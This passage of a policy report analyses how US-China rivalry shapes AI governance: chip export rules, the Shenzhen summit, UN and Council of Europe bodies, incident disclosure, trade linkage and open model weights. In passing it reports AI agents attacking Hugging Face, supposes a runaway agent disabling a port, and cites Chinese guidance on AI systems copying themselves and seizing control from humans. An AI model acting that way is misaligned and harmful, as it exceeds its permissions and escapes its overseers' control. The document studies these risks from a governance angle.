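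The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the sellers file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to more chips.

The department justifies the rule partly on safety grounds, arguing that an adversary could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. That argument has some merit, because a laboratory with fewer chips will usually take longer to reach a dangerous capability. But a Chinese company cannot gain access under the rule by proving that its models are safe, so the rule gives nobody in China a reason to adopt safeguards.

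The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. The story also links the timing to domestic pressure on Commerce officials over reports that they had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China praised the rule and said the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

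Beijing condemned the rule on 17 November, accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). However, Beijing did not cancel the meeting.

On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and he vowed to oppose efforts to control or stifle it. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation, but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports the word as "robust". Rejecting "globalist" regulation would be an objection to international rules, while rejecting "robust" regulation would also cover strict American laws. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC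 Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) also has "globalist", which fits Trump's earlier statements better.

Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks at his meeting with Trump that day. Their positions are compatible, because Trump was rejecting rules made by international bodies and Xi was proposing coordination between two governments. Headlines nevertheless set the two men against each other, as in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

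The next day Bessent announced the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions and said competition over AI would not affect it. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed on that week required either of them to give up chips, models or secrets.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

Trump's objection to global rules affects the United Nations most directly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate said the panel went beyond the United Nations' authority and competence.

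Panel members serve as individuals, so American scientists sit alongside Chinese ones despite the US government's vote. The panel's main task is to summarize the evidence each year, without making recommendations. The International AI Safety Report already provides a similar summary, but the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and draws more of its members from developing countries.

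The Global Dialogue is open to every state, and companies and researchers can take part. The General Assembly scheduled sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussions, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Military AI is outside the mandates of both bodies, so neither could take up the Shenzhen understanding.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only binding treaty of the group, a convention on AI that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration but has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only once the treaty is in force and every existing party agrees.

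Even if China joined, the convention would do little about extreme AI risk. It excludes national defence, mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use, and does not require states to apply it to national security. Each government can apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take other suitable measures. Its drafters have also published a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, which governments can use without joining.

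| Body | United States | China | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Voted for them | Yearly summaries of evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Opposes UN governance of AI | Supports it | Discussion and chairs' summaries |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Human rights duties for states that ratify |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Training and cooperation so far |
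| Network of testing institutes | Member | Outside | Joint tests and guidance |

Only the two UN bodies are meant to include both countries, and Washington rejects the idea behind them.

### Withholding news of incidents

Rivalry makes it riskier for either country to warn the other, because a warning reveals information about the sender's models and safeguards. A rival is more likely than a friendly country to try to steal the model, exploit a weakness or use the warning in propaganda.

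Suppose an incident could do 100 units of damage at home unless the other country helps, and disclosing it would do 5 units of harm. The government should send a warning if it sees more than a 5% chance that the damage will occur. If rivalry raises the harm from disclosure to 20 units, the chance has to exceed 20%, and incidents with a chance between 5% and 20% go unreported. After a near miss, the main remaining reason to send a warning is to help the other country avoid the same accident, and a government that welcomes its rival's setbacks may not count that as a benefit.

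Indirect evidence for this effect comes from September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models even from Britain's testing institute. A government that keeps information about its models from an ally is unlikely to volunteer it to China.

The known failures to warn have explanations other than rivalry, though. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Australia is not a rival in frontier AI. The company attributed the delay to its unfinished investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour, which engineers in China can read. No public case shows either government hiding an AI incident from the other because of rivalry. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully hidden incident would leave no public trace.

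### Tying safety to trade

Linkage begins when one government notices that the other wants something badly. If Washington shows that it cares about an incident channel, Beijing can ask for chips in return. Washington may then pretend to care less so that Beijing asks for less. Each side therefore has a reason to understate its concern about a danger they both face.

The two governments have made such bargaining easy. The AI dialogue is part of their economic and trade talks, and Bessent leads the American side. His department also helped write the new chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Chinese officials therefore discuss AI safety with someone partly responsible for the restrictions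 they most dislike. Fudan University calls progress on chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. On that view, a stalemate over chips would count as bad faith on safety.

China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, then suspended them after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will have less time for it because they will be busy with tariffs.

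The main evidence against linkage is that the leaders still discussed safety in Shenzhen despite the new chip rule. China's limited interest in the H200 also makes chips less useful in bargaining, since Beijing is unlikely to concede much for permission to buy something it has mostly declined. The same is not true of the newest chips and the foreign data centres that rent them out. Chinese companies have relied on those data centres, so the November rule may cause more resentment once the 90 days run out in February.

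Linking AI safety talks to trade could help in some cases. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust. A larger bargain might offer China chips in exchange for outside checks on how it uses them. China would probably not accept those checks for the sake of safety alone. But any later dispute over tariffs could undo such a bargain.

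### Drawing third countries into rival forums

A country without frontier developers may care more about getting AI than about controlling it. China offers such countries training places and freely available models. The United States offers access to the best chips, and in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of partners that aims to secure supplies of chips and the minerals used to make them. Countries that join a forum for these benefits may later adopt its standards. If the forums' standards differ, a company could face incompatible rules, and a warning might reach only some of the countries that need it.

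The rivalry pulls Brazil and Indonesia in both directions. They are founding members of WAICO and also among the five countries that now need licences for American chips. The new rule gives them a reason to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on their territory, but it also supports the Chinese argument that American technology comes with conditions. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Governments that cannot predict such decisions may want a second supplier.

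Countries have not, however, sorted themselves into two blocs. Singapore belongs to the network of testing institutes and to Pax Silica, but it faces the same licence requirement as Brazil. The vote on the UN panel split the United States from most of its allies, and WAICO members can still work with American or European bodies. Most governments seem to be avoiding an exclusive commitment to either power. This is useful for safety because a country on good terms with both could pass on a warning when they are not speaking to each other.

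The forums also do different work at present. WAICO has broad published aims but has so far mainly offered help with development, while the testing network compares methods for measuring dangerous capabilities. Pratt's research on forum shopping suggests that rival bodies do most harm when one can replace the other. That would happen if WAICO began certifying frontier models as safe under tests that the network's members did not recognise, because a developer could then choose whichever certificate was easier to get.

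### Loosening rules at home

The fear of falling behind can weaken rules even in countries that favour them. A safety test delays a release, so a company that has to run one will lose customers to a foreign competitor that does not. The company then asks its government to relax the requirement. If the government agrees, companies elsewhere can cite its decision when they demand the same.

American politicians have made this argument. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, which supporters defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. That December President Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones.

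These efforts have had limited success. The Senate removed the ban from its bill by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 53 stayed in force after Trump's order, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their own laws. Companies do not always push for looser rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws, citing competition with China. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California for a stricter law.

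Rivalry explains only part of the delays in Europe. The European Commission postponed the rules on high-risk systems mainly because the technical standards were not ready. It also presented the change as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for extreme AI risk, kept their original dates.

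Rivalry has also led the US government to tighten some controls. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models and asked OpenAI to limit its next release. A government racing a rival has good reason to keep dangerous tools from its enemies, but less reason to accept checks that slow its own companies. Rivalry may therefore strengthen rules against theft and leaks while weakening rules on testing and disclosure. Both kinds of rule are equally relevant to dealing with an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

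### Cooperation on shared dangers

Defenders of the current approach reply that rivals have always cooperated on dangers that threaten both of them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while competing almost everywhere else. Bessent applied similar reasoning to AI in May, when he said the planned protocol would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University notes that this shifts the discussion from the two countries' own military and intelligence competition to a shared enemy.

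The United States and China share an interest in preventing some AI harms. Neither government wants a terrorist to have a model that can help design a pathogen, and neither gains if a runaway agent disables a port. They can also share advice on protecting model weights from criminals without revealing much about their own models.

Coordination on hacking is harder because the two governments disagree about who poses the threat. Bessent has complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and Beijing accuses Washington of hacking too. A safeguard that stops a criminal gang may also hinder a state's own hackers. Limits on frontier development are even harder to coordinate because neither government can count the other's training runs the way governments once used satellites to count missile launchers.

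The Shenzhen week therefore supports the reply less than it first appears to. A better test would be a warning that embarrassed the sender, or a joint safeguard that made companies in both countries lose some business.

### Loss of control and open weights

Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights would be a good subject for that test, because Chinese official documents describe the danger clearly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later with the backing of China's internet regulator, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned that flaws in open models can spread to the products that other developers build on them.

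These documents are guidance, and the committee published the framework in both English and Chinese, so it was partly meant for foreign readers. But officials wrote it for Chinese companies to use, which makes it better evidence of concern than a summit speech.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have released many of the world's most popular open models. In 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American models. According to Fudan University, developers worldwide increasingly prefer Chinese models because they perform well at little or no cost.

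Chip controls probably encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company with too few chips to serve customers around the world can still reach them this way, because users run the models on their own computers. As more of the world builds on Chinese models, Washington can achieve less by withholding American ones. The United States has responded by competing, and its AI Action Plan urges American companies to release open models too.

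Both governments thus encourage the release of open models. If someone used one in a serious attack, the governments could warn each other through an incident channel, but neither could switch off the copies. Precautions have to come before release. For instance, the two countries could agree that their developers will test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking before publishing its weights. The published US-China texts contain no agreement of this kind.

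China would give up more under such an agreement, because its leading companies depend more on open releases, while the strongest American models are closed. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously chips.
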